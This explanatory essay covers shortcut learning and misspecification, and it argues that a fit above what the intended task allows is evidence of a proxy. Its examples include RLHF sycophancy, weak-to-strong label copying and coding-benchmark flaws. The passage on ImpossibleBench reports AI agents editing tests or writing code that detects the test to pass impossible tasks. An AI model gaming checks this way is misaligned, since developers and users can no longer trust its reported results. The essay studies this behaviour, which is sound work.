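# When a Good Fit to the Training Data Is Evidence Against Having Learned the Intended Task

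## Fit to the training data and the task that was meant

In machine learning, engineers collect data, such as labelled photographs, recordings of an expert at work or people's choices between two answers, to stand in for a task they cannot write down as rules. They then adjust a model until its outputs match the data. A closer match usually means that the model has learned the task better, but sometimes the model that matches best relies on something other than the task and performs the task worse.

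The simplest case is a self-driving car, which De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* as an illustration rather than an experiment they ran. Two neural networks learn to drive by predicting what a human driver did in each frame of a recording. One is given the full camera image, which shows the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other is given the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low error on the recordings, but only the one with the masked image drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network with the full image has learned to brake only when the light is on. When that network is driving, nobody presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the network does not brake.

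Such a rule can score well because each braking episode lasts for many frames. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds at a time and the camera takes ten frames a second. "Brake if the light is on" then gives the right answer in 29 of the 30 braking frames. It gets only the first frame wrong, and that is the only one in which the driver had to make a decision.

### The basic terms

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the training signal. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer in the data. If the driver braked and the network gave braking a probability of 0.9, the loss on that frame is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. For a model f, with inputs X and labels Y from a source P, training tries to bring down the average

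R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. The source P, with all its regularities and errors, is the *training distribution*. *Fit* means how well a model's outputs match the training signal, so a low loss is a good fit.

Engineers have only a sample from P, and a model might do well on that sample by accident. They therefore set some examples aside at random, train on the rest, and measure the loss on these *held-out data*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare a good held-out result to a contract that covers only the model's average performance on future data from P.

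The *intended task* is what the designers want the model to do, such as stopping for pedestrians. It does not appear in the formula, where Y records only whether the driver braked. A *proxy* is a rule other than the intended task that also scores well on the training signal, such as "brake if the light is on". A *shortcut feature*, such as the light, predicts the label in the training distribution but is not part of the intended task. Many researchers call this a spurious feature.

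*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a strict definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it does not. The brake light meets this definition. In the recordings, seeing the light as well as the road makes the driver's next action easier to predict, because a driver who has begun to brake usually keeps braking. When the car drives itself, the light adds nothing to what the road already shows about whether to stop.

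### Where the training signal comes from

In supervised learning, the training signal is a label that someone has given each example, such as "cow" for a photograph or "malignant" for a lesion. The model predicts a label, the loss compares it with the given one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the difference. A model can fit the labels without learning the intended task if the labeller made mistakes or if some other cue in the input correlates with the label. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph, in which case the ink predicts the label better than any inspection of the skin could. But a network meant to help with diagnosis has to work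 on skin that nobody has marked yet.

Behavioural cloning applies the same method to actions. Each training example pairs what an expert observed at one moment with what the expert then did, and the network learns a *policy*, a rule that leads from observations to actions. This training is ordinary supervised learning. The problem starts in a *rollout*, when the policy acts and its actions affect what the camera shows next. De Haan and colleagues trace the problem to the expert's previous situation and action, which together shape everything in the current observation. The recordings therefore contain many traces of what the expert has just done, and the network can learn to treat a result of braking as a reason to brake. Their experiments on simulated control tasks also showed the effect.

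Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for turning a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out three steps. Developers first train the model to follow users' questions, typically by having it imitate good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In the standard version, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain for statisticians, the reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

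P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of one point means A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. Training also fits the data here, by picking the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A recorded choice shows which answer the rater preferred but not why. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A reward model that scored length would fit this comparison as well as one that scored accuracy. Developers collect many comparisons,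 and in a large set short correct answers will sometimes beat long wrong ones. That helps only if raters do not favour length, and Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in such data, along with *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users' stated beliefs even at the expense of truth. He adds that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown.

RLHF has a further weak point, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and the language model then trains against the approximation. Liu and colleagues warn that the language model may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. Developers therefore usually maximise the reward minus a penalty,

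E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that the new model π gives to possible answers have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty limits how far the model can drift. It does nothing to correct the scores.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

*Overfitting*, in which a model fits its training data too well, is a different problem from learning a task other than the one intended, and it is much easier to catch.

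Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network can fit its training data perfectly without learning the intended task. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced the labels with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on it. A small version of the Inception network matched 100% of the random training labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, which is no better than guessing. The same architecture trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training images, and scored between about 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on the training settings. Only test accuracy distinguished the network that had learned to recognise the objects from the one that had memorised random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error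 rose steadily with the share randomised.

Held-out data detect overfitting well, even when they are reused many times. In Kaggle competitions, contestants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, and a separate set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The repeated checking could easily have led contestants to overfit to the first set, but *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which compares the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions, reports little evidence of substantial overfitting.

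None of this helps with the brake light, because the held-out frames come from the same recordings, in which the light is on while the driver brakes. Held-out photographs of lesions also have ink on them, and raters who like long answers also like them in the held-out comparisons. Systematic labelling errors have the same effect. If labellers make a certain mistake throughout, the held-out set will contain it too, and a model that reproduces it will be marked correct. Collecting more data from the same source does not solve the problem either, since the new examples have the same cues and mistakes.

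Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, put overfitting and shortcuts into one scheme that sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Only some of all possible rules fit the training set. Only some of those also pass a test on new examples from the same distribution, and only some of that smaller group pass a test on data from a shifted distribution, in which some of the old regularities no longer hold. Researchers call the scores on these two tests *in-distribution* and *out-of-distribution* accuracy. Their toy example is telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller.

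| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | passes | fails | fails |
| Go by position in the picture | passes | passes | fails if positions change |
| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | fails if sizes change |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

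A simple three-layer network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on these pictures did very well on held-out ones but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position. The same researchers stress in *Shortcuts*, a plainer account in The Gradient, that the training pictures contain no reason to prefer shape. People find the result perverse because they go by shape themselves. The network's design matters too. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

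A shifted test, as in the last column of the table, exposes only the shortcuts that it disturbs. Pictures with varied sizes would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the position rule would still get a perfect score. A model can therefore pass one shifted test without doing the intended task.

The toy problem is also milder than the brake light in one respect. Shape and position both predict the label perfectly, so position adds nothing for a model that already uses shape, and it would not count as spurious under the strict definition. In contrast, a model that uses the light or the ink can fit the training data better than one that uses only the road or the skin, because the light and the ink carry information about the label that the road and the skin do not.

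Real systems show the same split between tests. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on how common pneumonia was there. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, builds its shifted test by pairing an instruction with a visual cue that accompanied a different task in training. It then counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the one in the instruction.

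### What a better fit usually means

A good fit to the training data is usually good news, and leading AI developers treat it that way. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki argues that today's methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed held-out set from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in basing limits on AI on such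 a figure, but agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. Language models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on unfamiliar data. This link is regular enough that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) subtracts it before comparing models further.

The usual pattern plausibly arises because a crude cue can lower a model's loss only so far. Grass predicts cows until a cow turns up on a beach, and if the training photographs include enough cows on beaches, the model can lower its loss further only by recognising the cow. The brake light on the dashboard has the opposite effect. Even a network that has learned to use all the information in the view of the road cannot predict exactly when this particular driver will brake, and the easiest way to remove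 the remaining loss is to use the brake light.

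## Why a good fit can count against a model

A network that matches 97% of its held-out labels may have learned the intended task or a proxy, and the score is evidence about which. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much the score is worth. In odds form it reads

P(task | fit) / P(proxy | fit) = [P(task) / P(proxy)] × [P(fit | task) / P(fit | proxy)].

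The left side is the odds that the model learned the task rather than the proxy, given the fit. The first bracket is the odds before seeing the fit, which depend on how readily training finds each rule. The last bracket, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of this fit under the task divided by its probability under the proxy. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for the task and the fit is three times as probable under the proxy, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the probability that the model learned the task drops from 90% to 75%.

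Usually the likelihood ratio is above one, so a good fit is evidence that the model has learned the intended task. A model that identifies cows by the grass around them might recognise 90% of cow photographs, so a score of 97% makes it unlikely that the model relies on grass alone.

If both rules would fit equally well, the ratio is one and the score doesn't favor either rule. This is *underspecification*, a term D'Amour and colleagues apply to any training procedure that could return many different models with similar held-out performance. A procedure that selects models only by that performance will return an arbitrary one of them, even if one of them does the task.

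The ratio falls below one when the observed fit is more probable if the model learned the proxy than if it learned the intended task. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) call the underlying condition *misspecification* in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. It requires a proxy that fits the training data better than the intended task can. The *ceiling of the intended task* is the highest fit that a model doing the task correctly could reach, and any fit beyond it must come from something other than doing the task correctly.

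A model can score above the ceiling by reproducing wrong labels or by using extra cues such as the brake light and the surgical ink. It can also do so when the reward depends on something besides the intended task, as when padding raises the score of an answer that is already as accurate as it can be.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish misspecification, where the data favour the proxy, from underspecification, where the data leave the choice open. Under misspecification, networks trained in identical ways should all show the same defect. Underspecification allows networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, to score alike on held-out data but behave very differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in every application they tested, from medical imaging to language, so misspecification is not the default explanation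 when a model with a good fit fails.

Evidence can be too good outside machine learning as well. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a police line-up. A witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the police have botched the line-up, in which case witnesses pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. With ten, it is only about 59%, because ten identifications in a row are improbable in a fair line-up, even if he is guilty, and quite likely in a botched one. Adding more witnesses who agree can only bring the probability back towards the initial 50%, whereas a fit above the ceiling can push the probability that a model has learned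 the intended task far below its starting point.

### A worked example

Suppose a network sorts photographs into two classes, and engineers check it against 10,000 held-out labels. Of these, 6% are systematically wrong, meaning that the errors follow a pattern a model can learn from the input. For instance, the labellers might call every husky a wolf. A model that got every photograph right would disagree with 600 labels, so 94% is the highest score a model can get without reproducing any of the errors.

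Real models slip. One that does the task but errs on 2% of the photographs agrees with 0.94 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.02 = 92.24% of the labels, where the last term counts slips that happen to coincide with the labellers' mistakes. One that copies the labellers, huskies included, and slips on 2% agrees with 98%. Now the network scores 97%. What this does to the odds depends on what the engineers know about the labels:

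| Label errors | Fit of a model that does the task (2% slips) | Fit of a model that copies the labellers (2% slips) | Effect of an observed 97% on the odds for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, systematic | about 92% | 98% | they collapse |
| None | 98% | 98% | none |
| Systematic, anywhere from 0 to 10% | 88% to 98% | 98% | they fall to about 0.3 of their earlier value |
| 6%, random | about 92% | about 92% | none, but the score itself is suspect |

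With 6% systematic errors, and each label treated as an independent trial, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9224 / 0.98)^9700 × (0.0776 / 0.02)^300 ≈ 3 × 10^−79.

That exponent is unreliable because it assumes slip rates of exactly 2%, and even a copier with that rate would be unlikely to score 97%. But the conclusion holds if the slip rate could be anything from 0 to 10%, with all values equally likely. A copier with 3% slips would score 97%, while a model that does the task would score at most 94%, even with no slips.

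*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) compares a model that reports the truth with one that answers as a human labeller would. The two have equal loss when the labels are perfect, but any systematic error in the labels gives the model that copies the labeller a lower loss, because it reproduces the error.

Engineers seldom know what share of the labels is wrong. Suppose it could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, again with all values equally likely. A model that does the task can then reach 97% only if fewer than 3% of the labels are wrong, which has a probability of 0.3. If 97% is within its reach, the model is about as likely to score 97% as a copier is. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.3, which reduces the odds that the model learned the task from 9 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, or from a probability of 90% to 73%. Under these assumptions, the ratio is roughly the probability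 that the ceiling lies above the observed fit. At an observed 99% it would be about 0.1, so the higher score is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn the task.

Experimenters can make this comparison directly when they have the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes experiments in which strong "student" language models were trained on labels from weaker "supervisor" models, with the correct labels kept for checking. A student that did the task perfectly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The students often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. This happened on language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences.

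### Random errors

A labeller who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes *random* errors, which have no pattern in the input. No model can predict these errors on new photographs, so a copier scores the same 92% as a model that does the task. A held-out score of 97% would be more than twelve standard errors above the 94% ceiling and a good reason to suspect the data. Held-out items may have leaked into training, or the errors may have a pattern after all.

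A network can beat the ceiling on its training items by memorising which labels are wrong. This overfitting normally shows up on held-out data, but it can do further harm when shortcut features are also present. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the region of the world predicted the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that had memorised every training label, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. The two accuracies rose together among networks trained on clean labels and, less closely, among those trained on the noisy labels without memorising them all, for example because training stopped early.

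The proposed explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by giving weight to details unrelated to the task. Those details do little harm on data from the same distribution as the training set, but cause errors when the data shift. In a simpler simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data. When the share of wrong labels is fixed, a larger set has more of them to memorise.

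### Choosing the best of many models

Developers usually train many models, with different settings and seeds, and keep the one that fits best. Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a copier that scores 98%, and the rest produce models that do the task and score 92%. If developers train 100 models and keep the best, they end up with a copier whenever the batch contains at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a run picked at random. Under plain underspecification, selecting by fit would not make this failure more likely, because the proxy would fit no better than the intended task.

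The same thing happens when developers choose among stages of one training run. On the language tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stopping at the stage that best matched the supervisor's labels gave worse students than stopping at the stage that best matched the correct labels. Those students recovered 10 percentage points less of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and what the strong model could reach with correct labels.

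Researchers can also miss the problem because of which models they compare. Teney and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, producing 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse on shifted data, although the in-distribution differences were small. The pattern became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for the full ten passes. An earlier large study had found no such trade-off on any dataset, which Teney and colleagues attribute to a narrow choice of models. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, but do not claim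 to know how common such cases are.

### The ceiling is an estimate

All of this depends on knowing roughly where the ceiling lies. One approach is to ask many people to label the same items. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use this to estimate the *Bayes error*, the lowest error that any classifier could reach. With two classes it is

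β = E[min(p, 1 − p)],

where p is the probability that an item gets the first label. If 80% of labellers say "animal", the best possible guess is wrong 20% of the time, and averaging such figures over all items gives β.

Ishida and colleagues tried the method on the CIFAR10 photographs, for which about 50 people had labelled each test image. The Vision Transformer, an image network, had a lower error than the estimated minimum, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. They first suspected overfitting to the test set, but the result held on a fresh one. More likely, the estimate was too high. The 50 labellers had seen only tiny, downscaled images, while the original labels came from search terms that people had then checked, so the new labellers were less certain than the original labels warranted. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels drawn from the 50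 people's answers, its error was level with the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

Repeated labelling detects random errors but misses shared ones. If all 50 people call the husky a wolf, the estimated error is zero because nobody disagrees. Finding the ceiling of the intended task therefore requires someone who knows the right answer.

Even expert audits of coding benchmarks leave a lot of room for doubt. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. An AI agent gets a description of a problem, and its repair must pass tests that it never sees. Some tests require details that the description leaves out, such as the name of a new function, so they reject correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that an audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% (about 82) of 138 tasks that OpenAI's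 model o3 did not solve consistently. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model correctly recalled in its written reasoning which software release introduced it. OpenAI treated this as a sign that the model had seen the answers in training, which is the odds argument applied to single tasks.

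Scores on the successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, show how crude such a ceiling is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken, but the best pass rate had already reached 80.3%. A score above about 70% doesn't necessarily mean that a model cheated. Some broken tasks have tests that are too lax, which raises scores, and overly strict tests still accept some correct repairs. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for overly strict tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% in Pro. On average, the top 30 submissions passed 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified, against 88% of the others. An agent may pass a flagged task because it remembers the original repair, or because it picks the same error message as the original programmer, as most programmers would.

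Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 repairs that had failed now passed. Some of those repairs were probably wrong, since 29% also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. So the strict tests do lower scores, but the exact amount is unknown.

A tester can avoid the estimate by building tasks with a ceiling of zero. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, and told agents to follow the description. A model that does so can never pass, so a single pass shows that the model didn't follow the description. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result had been changed, and 2.9% of similar tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a collection of smaller programming problems. Some models edited the tests, and others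 wrote code that detected the test and returned the result needed to pass.

### What training finds, and what a model outputs

The prior odds matter too. If training hardly ever finds the proxy, the task may still be more likely than the proxy even when the likelihood ratio is low. A labeller's mistakes can be hard to learn, for example because they follow no simple rule. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove bounds that capture the idea that a strong student corrects a weak teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

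The strength of this protection depends on the number of mistakes. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that prefers the honest rule on perfect data would still find it if the number of errors were small enough, but they think it is hard to predict how small. A rough calculation suggests that the margin could be small. Suppose training worked like Bayesian updating, which it does only loosely, and initially favoured the task over copying by a million to one. If each rule gives its own answer a probability of 0.98, every systematic mistake in the labels is 49 times as probable under copying as under the task, so four mistakes would be enough to make copying the more probable rule.

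The odds formula also treats the task and the proxy as alternatives, but one model may have learned both. A network can compute the features that the task requires and still output the proxy's answer because that answer had the lower loss. A fit above the ceiling is evidence about which answer the model gives, but it doesn't show what else the model could have answered. GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible tasks fits this reading. Zhong and colleagues found that changing the wording of the instructions lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1% on the LiveCodeBench tasks with openly contradictory tests. The strictest wording told the model to stop and explain if the tests conflicted with the description. A model that could only satisfy tests could not have complied. The same wording lowered o3's pass rate only to 33%.

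## Shortcut features in supervised learning

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on the patient's next X-ray. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a network that was meant to recognise collapsed lungs but learned to use the tube as a cue. Like the surgical ink on skin lesions, the tube appears only after a doctor has made the diagnosis.

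### A linear example

Teney and colleagues reduce the problem to a linear model with two kinds of feature. One kind bears the same relation to the label everywhere. The other kind, the shortcut, is a noisy copy of the label, and the amount of noise differs between the training distribution and the shifted data. The smallest case has one feature of each kind:

y = x + e,

s = y + u.

Here y might be how ill a patient is, x what the lung tissue shows, and s some trace of the treatment. x, e and u are independent and have mean zero. x and e have variance 1, and u has variance 0.25 in training. Training minimises the model's mean squared error in predicting y.

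A model that uses only x does best by predicting x itself. Its error is then e, which has a mean square of 1. This is the lowest mean squared error possible on the intended task in this example, and a model can get below it only by using s.

Now let the model use s as well. It has two estimates of y: x is off by e, with variance 1, and s is off by u, with variance 0.25. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so s gets four times the weight of x, and the prediction is 0.2x + 0.8s. Subtracting this from y leaves an error of 0.2e − 0.8u, with a mean square of

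0.04 + 0.64 · Var(u).

The training error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, a fifth of the error from x alone. The error is also 0.2 on held-out data from the same source, because u has the same variance there.

If the variance of u rises to 4, the same predictor has an error of 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6, while predicting from x alone still gives an error of 1. The two errors are equal when the variance of u is 1.5. If the shortcut reverses, so that s = −y + u, and u has its original variance of 0.25, the predictor's error is 5.96.

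The shortcut is still useful when it is noisier. A model trained on the shifted data would predict 0.8x + 0.2s and get an error of 0.8, which is better than using x alone. The original model does harm by giving s a weight of 0.8, which was right for the training data but is far too high after the shift.

Models that are only partly trained, or trained with other settings, may put less weight on s. If the weight on s is w and the weight on x is 1 − w, the error is (1 − w)² + w² · Var(u):

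| Weight on s | Error in training (variance of u 0.25) | Error after a mild shift (0.5) | Error after a large shift (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Training pushes the weight towards 0.8. If the shift is mild, nearly every step towards 0.8 also lowers the shifted error. If the shift is large, the shifted error falls until the weight reaches 0.2 and then rises steadily. A researcher who plots one error against the other could therefore find a positive or an inverse relation, depending on the size of the shift and which rows of the table the models come from. Much of the dispute over real networks is about these two factors.

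Teney and colleagues prove that if the noise in the shortcut features changes enough between the two distributions, giving a linear model one more shortcut feature lowers its in-distribution error and raises its error on the shifted data. The theorem covers any number of features.

### Inverse patterns in trained networks

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17, where the task is to tell whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the shifted data come from a hospital that contributed no training data. The 1,000 models with retrained last layers all had in-distribution accuracy within a narrow range.

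To get models outside that band, Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at a time on the same fixed image features and penalised them for resembling one another. The loss was

L = L_classification + λ · Σ ∇g_i · ∇g_j,

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers. The gradient ∇g_i shows which features would change classifier i's top output if they changed slightly. When two classifiers respond to the same features, the product of their gradients is large, so the penalty pushes them towards different features. The weight λ was 10, chosen because it gave a wide range of in-distribution accuracies.

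With these models added, the plots showed accuracy at the new hospital first rising with in-distribution accuracy and then falling, much as in the last column of the table. This pattern was clearer for some of the ten underlying networks than for others. The penalty is also artificial, and ordinary training of a tumour detector would not produce most of these models. But they show that the same features could be used to build better models for the new hospital, and that choosing by in-distribution accuracy would have rejected those better models.

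The trade-off comes from this way of training, not from tumour detection itself. Teney and colleagues note that other methods, which build in more knowledge of the task, beat their best models on both kinds of data at once.

On the other datasets, Teney and colleagues trained standard models with ordinary methods and no diversity penalty. They repeated every run with ten seeds and recorded both accuracies after each pass through the data.

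One of these datasets was Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset in which the model sorts birds into two classes and the background usually matches the class. Shifted performance is usually measured by *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird class and background. A model that relies on the background does badly on birds with backgrounds that don't match their class, even if its average accuracy is high. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% for ordinary training on this dataset. Teney and colleagues found the inverse pattern both when they trained a whole image network and when they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed one.

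Unlike Waterbirds, WildTime-arXiv has no deliberately added shortcut. A small language model sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, and the shifted data come from a different period. The stage of training with the best accuracy on the old period was not the best on the new one, and the training methods that did best on one period tended to do worse on the other.

### Evidence that both accuracies rise together

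Many more results suggest the opposite. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on shifted data. They put both accuracies on a *probit* scale, which stretches the regions near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points then fell almost exactly on a rising straight line, a pattern now known as *accuracy on the line*.

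For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR10 photographs and tested on a newly collected set of the same kind, a line relating performance on the original data to performance on the new set accounted for 99.7% of the variation. A similar line accounted for 98.4% among 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years. Miller and colleagues found that changing the size of the models, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line without changing the line itself. A better fit was therefore a reliable sign of better performance on those shifted sets.

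Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this should happen. Suppose the two classes are y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs for each form a round cloud in d dimensions, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and pushes the centres some distance in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with very high probability,

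Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, and the deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% in-distribution accuracy gets about 88% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

The random direction does little damage because, in a high-dimensional space, it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier relies on. The proof assumes that the shift is independent of what the classifier has learned, and Miller and colleagues note that the line can fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. Shortcuts can cause the same failure without an adversary. Moving from treated to untreated patients removes the chest tube, which is the feature the classifier learned to use.

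Miller and colleagues found exceptions in their own experiments. On Camelyon17, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on data from the new hospital. When they added plain random noise to the CIFAR10 test images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. They say researchers should not work only on in-distribution performance.

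Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran a broader study in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine kinds of image network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained them further on 36 datasets. This produced over 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of training set and shifted test set. Plotting shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy gave a clear rising line for only some pairs. In others, networks with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy differed widely on the shifted data (underspecification), all the networks failed on the shifted data, or the two accuracies were barely related. Higher in-distribution accuracy did not systematically go with lower shifted accuracy in any pair. The researchers concluded that maximising in-distribution accuracy was still a good strategy.

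A third line of evidence comes from testing whether leaving out the suspicious features helps. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and similar fields, and identified the features that causally influence the outcome. Models that used every available feature did better than models restricted to the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. The same happens in the linear example whenever the variance of u stays below 1.5. A feature that is only a consequence of the outcome can remain useful for prediction across many domains.

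### What the benchmarks leave out

Teney and colleagues reply that the earlier studies looked at too narrow a range of models. Wenzel and colleagues compared different architectures, expecting them to behave differently, but architectures often have the same inductive biases and fail in the same ways. Wenzel and colleagues also searched over learning rates and training lengths first, then kept four combinations that included the best performers for each architecture. This selection would leave few models that traded in-distribution accuracy for something else. Their data also included Camelyon17, where pooling different networks can hide the trade-off.

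Tuning for in-distribution accuracy affects other studies too. Spawrious, a benchmark that Teney and colleagues cite, tuned every method for the highest in-distribution accuracy and then reported no relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. All the methods had scored 98–99% in-distribution, so their scores varied too little to show a relation.

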